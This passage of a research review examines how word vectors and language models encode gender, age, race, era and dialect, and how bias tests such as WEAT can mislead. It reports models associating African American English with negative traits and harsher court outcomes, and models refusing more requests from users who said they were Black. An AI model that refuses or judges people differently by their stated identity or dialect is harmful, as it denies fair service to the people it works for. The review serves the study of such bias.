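The F1 of 80.7% is impressive only if it is the average of the scores for women and men. In the source data, women wrote 67% of the public figures' posts, so a program that labelled every writer a woman would have an average F1 of 40%, but an F1 of 80% for the class "woman" alone.

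Even then, the probe may not have detected gender. An athlete and an actress post about different things, while members of Congress mostly post about the same legislation and events. Lauscher and colleagues also describe splitting these posts 80/10/10 without keeping each person's posts in a single part, so the probe could learn to recognise individual celebrities. Testing it on people whose posts were not in the training data would show how much of the gap between 57% and 81% remains.

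Models trained on more text did better, but improved slowly. Lauscher and colleagues compared models trained on 1 million, 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion words. The three tenfold increases raised the average F1 by 2.6, 2.0 and 0.3 points. RoBERTa, trained on about 30 billion words, scored another 8.6 points higher. The researchers conclude that models need very large amounts of text to learn such social signals, but much less to learn grammar. However, the amount of text may not explain all of RoBERTa's gain, because the kind of text also differed. The smaller models learned from Wikipedia and self-published books, while RoBERTa's training text also included news and other web pages, which are closer to the posts in the test.

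Better general language ability didn't help either. DeBERTa models beat RoBERTa at judging whether sentences are grammatical, but not at age or gender.

### The age and education of a chatbot's user

Later probes were trained to detect traits of a chatbot's user. *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (2024) trained linear probes on Llama-2-Chat-13B to predict a user's age group, gender, education and socioeconomic status. The conversations were synthetic, with GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat playing users with a given trait. The probes scored between 0.94 and 0.98, which seemed to show that the chatbot represents its user's traits internally.

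*How High Is 0.6?* (2026) checked how much of this the wording of the conversations could explain. It trained classifiers on the text alone, without any language model's vectors:

| User's trait | Probe on the model's vectors | Wording alone |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Gender | 0.94 | 0.92 |
| Education | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Socioeconomic status | 0.97 | 0.96 |

The probes did no better than predictions made from the words alone, and the user's messages were enough for those predictions. So these scores can't show that the model infers anything about its users beyond what their wording reveals. They are also weak evidence about real people, because a chatbot playing a teenager probably uses more stereotyped language than a teenager does.

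The signal looks much weaker with real users. *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (2026) asked the model Kimi to guess the traits of people in the PRISM collection of conversations. Its F1 for gender was 58.6, compared with 49.8 for always choosing the most common group. It scored below that baseline for age (50.5 against 52.8) and education (33.0 against 59.7). These figures aren't directly comparable with the dashboard's, because they come from a different model and direct questions can miss information that a probe would find, as they did with Tam's tweets.

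Age is especially easy to confuse with register, because in ordinary collections of text older writers often write more formally. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested six frontier models on texts that break this link and whose writers' ages were on record. All six misjudged age. A probe for age needs the same kind of test, with formal texts by teenagers and casual ones by older writers.

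## Names and occupations: how detection differs from bias measurement

A probe's prediction of a writer's age can be checked against the writer's actual age. Bias measurement tests how strongly word vectors link chosen groups with chosen attributes, such as women with family, and there is no reference value to check the result against. Researchers have done both detection and bias measurement with the vectors for names and occupations, often with nearly the same arithmetic.

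### The Word Embedding Association Test

Psychologists measure associations in people with the Implicit Association Test, a timed sorting task. People are quicker, for instance, to pair flowers with pleasant words and insects with unpleasant words than the reverse. Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan (2016) built a version for word vectors, the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases*. The test became a standard tool after they published the work in *Science* in 2017 as *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*.

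The test takes two sets of target words, X and Y, and two sets of attribute words, A and B. The targets might be men's and women's names, and the attributes words for careers and families. Each target word w gets a score, the difference between its average cosine with the words in A and its average cosine with the words in B:

s(w) = mean cos(w, a) − mean cos(w, b)

The effect size compares the two sets of targets:

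d = (mean of s over X − mean of s over Y) / (standard deviation of s over X and Y together)

In an invented example with four names, "John" has an average cosine of 0.30 with the career words and 0.21 with the family words, so its score is 0.09. "Paul" scores 0.01, "Amy" 0.03 and "Lisa" −0.05. The men's names average 0.05 and the women's −0.01, a difference of 0.06. The standard deviation of all four scores is 0.05, so d is 0.06 / 0.05 = 1.2.

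Psychologists conventionally call a d of 0.8 a large effect, and d cannot go above 2. The statistic measures how cleanly the two groups separate, so a tiny difference in cosines can produce a very large effect size. For example, a d of 1.2 would stay the same if every score were a tenth as large.

To get a p-value, the test divides the targets into two equal groups in every possible way. The p-value is the share of these groupings that give a larger difference than the real one. With four names, there are six groupings. Only one of them, John and Amy against Paul and Lisa, gives a larger difference, so p is 1/6. With eight names on each side, there are 12,870 groupings.

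Caliskan-Islam and colleagues ran the test on GloVe vectors trained on 840 billion words of web text, using word lists from earlier psychological studies. Flowers were closer than insects to pleasant words (effect size d = 1.50), names typical of white Americans were closer to pleasant words than names typical of Black Americans (d = 1.41), and men's names were closer to career words than women's names were (d = 1.81).

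The last comparison had given an effect size of 0.72 in people, less than half that in the vectors. The two effect sizes can't be compared as amounts of bias, because the standard deviation in the human test measures how much people differ from each other, while in WEAT it measures how much words differ.

### The same score checked against the census

The same paper contains a companion test, the Word Embedding Factual Association Test, whose results can be checked against published figures. It scores each occupation by its average cosine with eight words for women ("she", "sister", "daughter" and so on) minus its average cosine with eight words for men, divided by the standard deviation of all 16 cosines. A regression line then predicts a published figure from the score.

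For 50 occupations, the scores correlated at 0.90 with the percentage of women in each occupation in 2015 US labour statistics. For 50 names that both men and women have, such as "Kelly" and "Jesse", they correlated at 0.84 with the percentage of people with each name who were women in the 1990 census. The names are the more demanding test because Caliskan-Islam and colleagues picked popular names from every part of the range between mostly male and mostly female, so separating "John" from "Mary" was not enough to produce a high correlation.

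This work uses the tools of bias measurement for detection. The researchers chose 16 words, much as one chooses seeds for an axis projection, and checked the result against an outside record. The score also has a different meaning. A strongly female score for "nurse" is correct in the companion test, because most nurses are women, but counts as bias in a bias test.

It is less clear that the vectors reflect the workforce itself. In *Word embeddings quantify 100 years of gender and ethnic stereotypes*, Garg, Schiebinger and colleagues (2018) measured how much nearer an occupation lies to words for women than to words for men in word2vec vectors trained on Google News. Census data explained 49.9% of the variation in these scores, a correlation of 0.71. The study used different vectors, a different score and a different list of occupations from the one that found a correlation of 0.90, so 0.90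 may not be typical.

Garg and colleagues also had online workers' ratings of how stereotypically male or female each occupation is. Among occupations with both kinds of data, the ratings explained 65.5% of the variation in the vectors' scores and the census 45.2%. After they removed the part of the scores and the part of the ratings that the census could predict, the remainders still correlated at 0.81. An earlier draft, Garg, Schiebinger and colleagues (2017), put the ratings and the census shares in one regression, and only the ratings had a significant effect.

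The vectors seem to reflect what people think about occupations, and they match the census largely because people are roughly right about who does which job.

### The two activities side by side

| | Detecting a hidden variable | Measuring bias |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the variable? | The researcher, by choosing the labels. With clustering, nobody chooses it in advance. | The researcher, by choosing the groups, the attributes and the words that stand for them. |
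| Is there an outside truth? | Usually: a dictionary, a census or a birth record. | Not for the strength of an association. Surveys of people's opinions come closest. |
| What number do researchers report? | Accuracy on held-out words, or a correlation with the recorded values. | An effect size, with a p-value from regrouping the target words. |
| What counts as an error? | A wrong label for a word, such as calling a Persian word Sanskrit. | A score that has another cause, such as how rare the names are. |
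| What does a null result mean? | This probe did not find the variable in these vectors. | These words show no difference on these attributes. Other words may. |

The last two rows cause the most trouble in practice. Researchers can count the errors in a detection study, but they can find errors in a bias score only by using other evidence.

### Clusters of names

Swinger, De-Arteaga and colleagues (2018), in *What are the biases in my word embedding?*, detected groups of names and then measured bias, without choosing the groups in advance. They took first names from US Social Security records, removed those that are also common words, such as "May", and sorted the remaining names' vectors into 12 clusters with k-means. They looked up who has these names only after clustering them.

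With the Google News vectors, two of the clusters were each 98% female, with average birth years of 1968 and 1983. One cluster was 70% Hispanic, and no other was more than 10% Hispanic. Another was 48% Black, and another consisted mainly of Israeli names, a group the researchers say they might not have thought to define. Each cluster contained more than a hundred names, so random clusters would all have had roughly the same make-up.

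*What's in a Name?* (2019) found much the same in a set of short biographies, although it represented each person's first and last names with a single vector. Six of its 12 clusters contained mostly white names and three contained mostly non-white ones. Some clusters also divided by gender.

This half of the work is detection, which is checked against birth records. The second half measures bias. Swinger and colleagues sorted 30,000 common words into 64 clusters, which corresponded to topics such as food, sport and occupations. Within each topic, they picked the three words that best fitted each group of names. To rule out chance, they applied 10,000 random rotations to the word vectors, keeping the name vectors fixed, and kept only the links whose strength the rotations rarely matched. This left 235 links in the Google News vectors.

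Some of the associations are harmless, such as "kosher" and "hummus" with the Israeli names. Among occupations, the older women's names were associated with "registered nurse" and "homemaker". A mostly male cluster of names that was 32% Black was associated with "cab driver" among occupations and "aggravated robbery" among crime words.

No record can show whether "cab driver" is the right answer, so the researchers asked online workers. The workers saw three words and several groups of names, about eight on average, and chose the group that society would stereotypically link with the words. Their most common choice matched the vectors 65% of the time, compared with about 12% for random guessing. The match rate was 80% for fastText vectors and 48% for GloVe. A mismatch is hard to interpret, because the vectors might contain a spurious link or a stereotype that the workers didn't know.

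The method also misses some groups. Clustering first names never produced a group for Asian Americans, even with many clusters, but clustering surnames did. Swinger and colleagues suggest that this reflects how Asian Americans choose first names. A missing cluster therefore doesn't show that the vectors are free of bias against that group.

### A century of stereotypes

Historians can't survey readers from 1910, so old books are an attractive substitute. Garg and colleagues used separate vectors for each decade from 1910 to 1990. They chose the groups in advance, representing men and women by words such as "he" and "she", and ethnic groups by surnames.

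In every decade, occupations with more women lay closer to words for women, though in the weakest decade the census explained only 12% of the variation. Occupations with equal numbers of men and women still lay closer to words for men. The average score moved steadily towards zero between the 1950s and the 1990s, as women's share of these occupations grew. The associations between adjectives and women also changed from one decade to the next, most of all between the 1960s and the 1970s, which Garg and colleagues connect with the women's movement.

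The evidence for the adjectives is weaker than for the occupations. The only checks on the adjectives were surveys from 1977 and 1990, in which people rated them as typical of men or women, and in one of those years the ratings explained only about 10% of the variation in the vectors' scores. This gives some support to a broad trend but very little to the score of a single adjective in 1910.

Surnames worked worse than gendered words. Census figures explained 28% of the variation in how close occupations were to Hispanic surnames, and 6.5% for Asian surnames. The occupation closest to white surnames was "smith", which is itself a white surname, so Garg and colleagues had to exclude it from their regressions. They could not study Black Americans this way because Black and white Americans share too many surnames.

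Kozlowski, Taddy and Evans (2018), in *The Geometry of Culture*, also chose their axes in advance, with seed pairs such as "man" and "woman" or "rich" and "poor". They checked the axes against a survey in which 398 Americans rated 59 items, including occupations, foods, sports and first names, for gender, class and race. The table shows how well the axes correlated with the ratings.

| Vectors | Gender | Race |
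|---|---|---|
| word2vec, Google News | 0.88 | 0.70 |
| GloVe, web pages | 0.90 | 0.42 |
| fastText, Wikipedia | 0.87 | 0.49 |
| word2vec, Google Books | 0.78 | 0.17 |

For class, the correlation with the survey was between 0.40 and 0.60. Google Books was the only source that covered the whole century, and Kozlowski and colleagues left race out of their historical analysis partly because the race correlation for Google Books was 0.17. The survey was a good outside check, because without it the race axis would still have produced a score for every word in every decade, with no sign of how poor the scores were.

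In their results, "journalist" moved from the masculine side of the gender axis to the feminine side over the 20th century. Men still made up most of the profession at the end of the century, so using the score to detect the makeup of the workforce would have given the wrong answer. As a measure of bias, meaning what the word suggested to people, the score was probably right, since the survey respondents also rated "journalist" as slightly feminine.

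Techno music is similar. The vectors and the respondents both placed it towards the white end of the race axis, although music historians trace its origins to Black artists in Detroit.

### Gender after debiasing

In 2016 Bolukbasi and colleagues defined a word's gender bias as its projection on the direction from "she" to "he". They set that projection to zero for every word that isn't gendered by definition, so the method changed "nurse" but not "mother". In 2018 Zhao and colleagues trained GloVe to concentrate gender in the last number of each vector, which users can then delete. Both methods greatly reduced bias by the 2016 definition.

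Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, tested whether gender could still be detected in word embeddings after debiasing. They took the 5,000 words with the strongest gender scores before debiasing, half male and half female, then trained a nonlinear classifier on 1,000 of them and tested it on the other 4,000. They also split the 1,000 words with the strongest scores into two clusters with k-means and counted how many fell in the cluster for their gender.

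| Method | Classifier, before | Classifier, after | Clusters, before | Clusters, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bolukbasi and colleagues | 98.3% | 88.9% | 99.9% | 92.5% |
| Zhao and colleagues | 98.7% | 96.5% | 100% | 85.6% |

After debiasing, "nurse" is no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it is still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher". Kozlowski and colleagues found that their gender axis accounted for only 0.57% of the variation among the Google News vectors, the same vectors that Bolukbasi and colleagues debiased. Removing a direction that accounts for so little variation leaves nearly all the distances between words as they were.

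In the simplified theory of hidden variables, each independent attribute has its own dimension, and deleting that dimension would delete the attribute. Gender evidently isn't independent of all other attributes. The words with the strongest male scores include "teammates" and "knee surgery", and those with the strongest female scores include "breastfeeding" and "diets". A classifier that had learned to recognise words about sport would label many of these words correctly without any direct information about gender.

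An association between words and gender would be a confound in a study of word origin, but it is what concerns Gonen and Goldberg, because a program that screens résumés could favour men through their vocabulary. Swinger and colleagues give an example of how this could happen even without names. In the Google News vectors, "hostess" is closer to "volleyball" than to "cornerback" (a position in American football), while "cab driver" is closer to "cornerback", so a sport listed on a résumé could affect which jobs a program matches to the applicant.

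The labels behind the 88.9% accuracy came from the original vectors, not an outside source, so the classifier recovered an earlier measurement. The experiment used only the most strongly gendered fifth of the vocabulary for the first method and the most strongly gendered tenth for the second, and results for mildly gendered words would surely be lower. Because the training words were a random sample, forms of one word could appear in both the training and test sets. This overlap can't explain the clusters, though, because they needed no training labels.

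Gonen and Goldberg also repeated three of the WEAT comparisons with first names in place of words like "he" and "she". All three remained statistically significant after both kinds of debiasing. A zero projection on one pair of words therefore didn't mean that associations with names like "Amy" and "John" were gone. Swinger and colleagues used their own method to test the vectors of Bolukbasi and colleagues and found far fewer significant links for the most strongly gendered clusters of names, but the clusters themselves still divided by gender.

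### Rare names and unpleasant words

Debiasing can hide information without removing it. A bias test can also give a score that has a cause other than bias, as van Loon, Giorgi and colleagues (2022) found in *Negative Associations in Word Embeddings Predict anti-Black Bias Across Regions*. They collected 1.12 billion tweets from 214 US metropolitan areas. Few areas had enough tweets to train good vectors from scratch, so they trained one word2vec model on a mixture of tweets from all the areas, then continued training a copy of it on 500,000 tweets from each area. They ran WEAT on every copy, using Black and white names and pleasant and unpleasant words.

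They compared the scores with five other measures for the same areas. The table gives standardised regression coefficients, which equal correlations in the first column. An asterisk marks a statistically significant result.

| Measure | No controls | Social and regional controls | Frequency of Black names | Share of Black residents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Implicit bias (timed sorting task) | 0.23* | 0.22* | 0.06 | 0.12* |
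| Explicit bias (self-reported) | 0.23* | 0.14* | 0.10 | 0.16* |
| Racial resentment | −0.19* | −0.10* | −0.05 | −0.09 |
| Opposition to affirmative action | −0.23* | −0.18* | −0.08 | −0.12 |
| Residential segregation | −0.19* | −0.12* | −0.12 | −0.12 |

In the first two columns, every link with WEAT scores remains significant after controls for poverty, education, population and region, but three of the five have the wrong sign. For example, areas with more racial resentment had lower anti-Black scores. In the third column, which controls only for the share of Black names among all the names counted, no link is significant.

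The most anti-Black bias shows up in the test on tweets from places where few Black people live. Van Loon and colleagues explain this by word frequency. People use positive words more often than negative ones, and word embeddings tend to place words of similar frequency near each other. A rare name therefore ends up closer to unpleasant words even if nobody writes anything unpleasant about the people who have it, and Black names are rare in tweets from those places.

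The case is strongest for implicit bias, where the coefficient falls from 0.22 to 0.06. It is weaker for segregation, where the coefficient is −0.12 with the social and regional controls and stays at −0.12 when name frequency is added. With 214 areas, a coefficient has a standard error of roughly 0.07, so the segregation coefficient's change from significant to not significant means little.

Frequency may also have affected the original result for Black and white names. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues deleted names that were too rare, along with an equal number of randomly chosen white names, but they did not match the two lists for frequency. According to van Loon and colleagues, Wolfe and Caliskan reported in 2021 that scores against minority names correlate highly with how often the names occur. Rarity could therefore account for part of the 1.41 effect size, but the published figures don't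 show how much. Running the test on Black and white names of equal frequency would give an estimate.

A probe that classified names as Black or white by their frequency would have a similar flaw, but a test on names of equal frequency would expose it, because the correct labels are available. Van Loon and colleagues needed surveys, census data and a large sample of tweets from each of 214 places to expose the flaw in WEAT.

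### How much depends on the words

Researchers now run these tests across many languages. *Gender stereotypes embedded in natural language are stronger in more economically developed and individualistic countries* applied WEAT to fastText vectors trained on Wikipedia for 82 languages and on a large web crawl for 75, mostly using translated English word lists. In such comparisons, researchers need to account for the size of the text collections as well as culture, since richer countries tend to have larger Wikipedias, and vectors trained on more text are more reliable.

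Translation is another difficulty. Mukherjee, Raj and colleagues (2023), in *Global Voices, Local Biases*, adapted the test to 24 languages, with native speakers correcting machine translations and adding five words to each category. For German, the gender result was significant with the Google Translate lists, but not with lists that combined the human translations, the added words and grammatically gendered forms. Human translation usually made effects larger in their data, so the added words are the likelier cause, and a conclusion about German culture shouldn't depend on that choice of words.

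The bias scores also depended on the method of extracting the vectors. Vectors from BERT's inner layers gave strong positive scores for Chinese and Japanese, while fastText vectors gave mixed or negative ones. Mukherjee and colleagues chose among ten methods by how much the cosines varied within each set of words. A method with more variation responds more to a change of words, but it doesn't necessarily measure bias more accurately.

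Even without a census to check it against, a bias score would be useful if it predicted how programs that use the vectors behave. However, a 2020 study by Goldfarb-Tarrant and others, cited by Van Loon and colleagues, found no meaningful correlation between the bias measured in word embeddings and the bias of the applications built on them.

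## Language models that act on an inferred century or dialect

Some researchers measure a language model's behaviour instead of examining its vectors with a probe. They train the model on a few dated words, or change only the dialect of a text, and record what the model does.

Testing whether a model treats two texts differently can show that it uses information in them, which a probe can't, but not which information it uses. The model may have inferred the century or the speaker behind each text, or it may only have responded to particular words.

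### Outdated bird names

In December 2025 Betley and colleagues reported an example of what they call weird generalization. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on short exchanges in which a user asks for a bird species and the assistant names one. The answers were 208 names from John James Audubon's *Birds of America* (1838) that have since gone out of use, such as "Arctic Yager" and "Black-capped Titmouse". Afterwards the model answered questions unrelated to birds as someone from the nineteenth century might, including how many states the US has and which inventions will most change everyday life in the next twenty years.

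To check whether the age of the names matters, Betley and colleagues compiled several lists for comparison, including 171 names from Audubon's book that are still in use, such as "Sharp-shinned Hawk". This is a strict control because these names come from the same source as the outdated ones and differ mainly in that they are still used.

*Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) tested the lists on two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Gemma 3 4B. The models gave nineteenth-century answers at most 4.9% of the time after training on the surviving names alone, and at most 10% after training on the outdated names alone. Betley and colleagues had also found no significant effect in Qwen3-8B, so the result for GPT-4.1 doesn't carry over to every model. In the small models, the persona became common only when the training data also contained many current names for contrast,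 and then only in prompts that resembled the outdated-name examples.

### Why bird names might imply a century

One way to understand the effect is as a calculation of odds. Each answer in the training data changes the odds that its author lived in the nineteenth century:

new odds = old odds × P(answer | nineteenth century) / P(answer | today)

Suppose an American asked to name a bird would give a now-outdated name half the time in 1838 and one time in a hundred today. Each outdated name then multiplies the odds that the speaker is from the nineteenth century by 50. Even if those odds start at one in a million, four outdated names raise them to about six to one.

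But the training data fit another hypothesis equally well, that the author lives today and uses old names only for birds. Adding more bird names would not distinguish the two hypotheses. The model's behavior on other subjects therefore depends on which pattern it learns more easily, and this may differ between GPT-4.1 and a small model.

*Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) lists three kinds of explanation that researchers have offered for side effects like this one. The first is persona selection, the idea that a model learns to imitate many kinds of writer in its initial training and that fine-tuning then selects one of them as a whole. The second is ordinary learning that depends on the data. The third is the geometry of the model's internal vectors. If outdated bird names share a direction with other words of their time, as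 the vectors for neighbouring years do, training on the names might push the model towards all those words. Ye and colleagues note that testing these theories requires many more examples than researchers had.

### An old vocabulary or an old point of view

A model could use old-fashioned words without answering as if the year were 1838, and a check by Clarke and colleagues suggests that this happens often. They had a language model judge whether each answer showed a nineteenth-century persona, and a human rater then reviewed 220 of the answers it had accepted. The rater found a coherent persona in only 55.5% of them. Much of the rest contained archaic or historical fragments without a consistent point of view. A second, stricter rater also scored 40 of the answers and found a coherent persona in 27.5% of them, compared with 47.5% for the first rater.

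Some of this behaviour seems to reflect an inferred date, but much of it seems to reflect surface vocabulary. Asking how many US states there are could help separate the two. A model that has inferred that the year is 1838 should answer 26, even in modern wording, whereas one that has only picked up the style might answer "fifty" in antique prose.

Other work also finds that models can pick up a period's style without its point of view. *Domain Adaptation and Reasoning Frameworks in Language Models* (2026) fine-tuned a model on astronomy texts that put the Earth at the centre of the universe. Its writing about astronomy became more hedged and scholastic, but it did not adopt a stable geocentric doctrine, and mentions of a moving Earth fell only from 8.3% to 5.7%. *Chronologic* (2026), a benchmark of how well models represent the past, cites a finding by Benjamin Breen that even initial training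 on nineteenth-century text doesn't necessarily give a model a coherent historical viewpoint. Imitating a period on request is much easier. When GPT-6 is told to write as of 1884, a program that dates texts by their style usually places the result within four years of that date. The instruction gives the year, though, so GPT-6 doesn't have to infer it.

A model may also act on a date while doing an unrelated task. *Who Warmed the Archives?* (2026) tested how well language models estimate temperatures from historical descriptions of the weather. Without worked examples, models from six independent families made errors that shifted warmer as the texts became more recent. The paper suggests that the models roughly infer the era from vocabulary or explicit dates, and that their prior knowledge then overrides the description. That is plausible, but explicit dates give the era directly, so repeating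 the test without them would show how much the vocabulary contributes.

### The same message in two dialects

Sociolinguists have long studied attitudes to dialects with the matched guise technique, in which people hear recordings in different dialects or languages and judge the speakers. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues adapted it to language models in *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024), which appeared in *Nature* as *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (2024).

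The study used 2,019 tweets in African American English, a dialect associated with the descendants of enslaved African Americans, and their translations into Standard American English. For example, "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream" became "I am so happy when I wake up from a bad dream". It also used 2,000 tweets in each dialect that were not translations of each other, because people who speak differently often talk about different things.

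They put each tweet into a prompt such as "A person who says [tweet] tends to be" and recorded the probability that the model gave to various next words. A word's association with African American English is the average, over all n pairs of tweets, of

log ( P(word | African American English version) / P(word | Standard American English version) )

If a model gives "lazy" a probability of 0.012 after one version and 0.010 after the other, the pair contributes log 1.2, or about 0.18. A general tendency to predict "lazy" cancels out because it affects both probabilities by the same factor. Hofmann and colleagues call the method Matched Guise Probing, although it doesn't train a probe.

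The study measured which adjectives 12 versions of five models (GPT-2, RoBERTa, T5, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4) associate with African American English. The adjectives came from studies that had asked Americans since 1933 to describe ethnic groups. GPT-4's five strongest associations were "suspicious", "aggressive", "loud", "rude" and "ignorant". A score compares each model's ranking of the adjectives with the ones people chose, and a random ranking gets 0.16. Four of the models scored between 0.32 and 0.47 against the answers from 1933, but only 0.19 to 0.23 against those from 2012, which is not significantly better than chance.

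The models also matched speakers with jobs. The words for 84 occupations were on average about 4% less probable after text in African American English. The occupations most associated with the dialect included cook, soldier and guard, and the least associated included professor, psychologist and economist. A job's association with the dialect explained 19% of the variation in how prestigious Americans consider it. For GPT-3.5 alone it explained only 2%, which could be due to chance.

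In the court experiments, the prompt stated that the speaker was accused of a crime, or had committed first-degree murder, with the tweet as the only evidence. The table shows how often the models preferred the harsher outcome.

| Model | Convicted, African American English | Convicted, Standard American English | Death sentence, African American English | Death sentence, Standard American English |
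|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 67.3% | 63.6% | 39.4% | 29.2% |
| RoBERTa | 72.7% | 60.9% | 33.4% | 30.0% |
| T5 | – | – | 13.1% | 13.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 52.5% | 34.5% | 41.0% | 30.2% |
| GPT-4 | 49.8% | 35.3% | 10.5% | 6.2% |
| All | 68.7% | 62.1% | 27.7% | 22.8% |

These are choices between two words in an artificial prompt, so they don't predict what a court system built on a language model would do. The pattern has exceptions. The largest GPT-2 convicted speakers of both dialects equally often, and the smaller RoBERTa gave more death sentences to speakers of Standard American English. But GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the most capable models in the test, had the largest gaps in conviction rates between the two dialects.

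### Why direct questions missed it

Hofmann and colleagues then used prompts that named race openly, such as "A person who is black tends to be". GPT-4's strongest associations were now "passionate", "intelligent", "ambitious", "artistic" and "brilliant". Testing GPT-4 only with such prompts would have revealed little wrong with it. Association tests on word vectors have a similar limitation, because they represent each group by names or words such as "she" and "he".

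Hofmann and colleagues blame the way developers train models. People recognise open racism, so developers filter it out of the training text and human raters discourage it in the answers, but nobody had done the same for prejudice against dialect. As evidence, they compared GPT-3 with GPT-3.5, its successor trained with human feedback. They scored how much more strongly each model associated Black people with the stereotypes of 1933 than with other adjectives. When the prompt named race, the score fell from 0.135 to −0.119. When only the dialect differed, it went from 0.153 to 0.187, a change that could be due to chance. A score of 0.187 means that the shift to African American English raised the probability of the stereotyped adjectives about 21% more than that of the others.

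### Race, dialect or bad spelling

Perhaps the models simply rate any unusual or careless text badly. Hofmann and colleagues tested this on GPT-2, RoBERTa and T5, using the same measure of stereotype strength:

| African American English | Strength | Compared with | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories rewritten in the dialect | 0.029 | The stories in Appalachian English | 0.015 |
| | | The stories in Indian English | 0.006 |
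| Tweets | 0.097 | Standard tweets with random errors | 0.048 |
| "finna" (about to) | 0.070 | "fixin to", a Southern equivalent | 0.033 |
| "she be drinking" (usually drinks) | 0.111 | "he am going", an invented error | −0.005 |

The random errors made the text harder for the models to process than the dialect did, yet evoked the stereotypes only half as strongly. That is still a substantial effect, which Hofmann and colleagues attribute to errors that happen to resemble the dialect, such as a missing "is". The evidence that other dialects don't have the same effect is weaker than the averages suggest. RoBERTa's score for Indian English was 0.046, close to its 0.053 for African American English, and T5 did not significantly associate the stereotypes with any of the three dialects.

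The tweets aren't perfectly matched either. One translator rendered "I'm finna go to sleep" as "I am finally going to sleep", and another replaced a racial slur, which the tweet used simply to mean a man, with "guy". The slur could make a speaker seem rude whatever the grammar. The short phrases avoid this problem because each pair differs in only one feature, as in "she finna help" and "she's gonna help". All eight features that Hofmann and colleagues tested evoked the stereotypes on average.

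The models therefore respond to features of the dialect, but this doesn't show that they infer the speaker's race. Parodies of African American English are common online, so a model could learn that "finna" goes with "ignorant" without representing who says it. If GPT-4 had inferred that the speaker was Black and then applied its associations with Black people, it should have answered "intelligent" and "brilliant", but it gave negative traits instead. Either it associates the dialect directly with those traits, or it does infer race and the training that suppresses stereotypes only works when a prompt names race. The experiments don't separate these two explanations.

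### Tests on later models

Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, had three models from 2024 (Llama 3.1 8B, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o mini) rate 2,019 pairs of tweets, scoring each tweet from 1 to 5 on 12 traits such as intelligence and rudeness. The models still rated African American English more negatively, and the gap grew when they were given both versions of a tweet together, as they might be when ranking job applicants. Fine-tuning Llama to give both versions the same score reduced the gap for several traits when it rated tweets one at a time, but not consistently when it compared them.

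The gap also grew when the prompt named the dialect. Kondapally and colleagues describe this as contrary to the earlier finding by Hofmann and colleagues, but the earlier prompts named a race and included no text by the speaker, whereas theirs named a dialect and kept the tweet. Training that discourages negative statements about Black people might not cover a label such as "AAVE" (African American Vernacular English, another name for the dialect).

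Haq and Saldías (2026), in *Dialect vs Demographics*, compared stated identity with dialect in two newer models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3-VL 8B. In some prompts the user claimed to be Black, Singaporean or white. In others the user made no such claim but wrote in African American or Singaporean English. The models refused more requests from users who said they were Black, but almost none written in dialect. If a model converted dialect into the same internal variable as a stated identity, you would expect both to change its answers in the same direction. However, the study used only one wording for each dialect, partly drafted by a language model, so some of the difference may come from those particular sentences.

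A test in which the dialect and the stated race conflict would be more informative. Researchers could give a model a tweet in African American English and state that its writer is white, or a tweet in Standard American English and state that its writer is Black. If the negative ratings followed the dialect regardless of the stated race, the model would be reacting to the language itself. If stating that the writer was white removed the negative ratings, the model had probably been inferring race. Kondapally and colleagues' labels always agreed with the text, and Haq and Saldías never combined a stated identity with a dialect.
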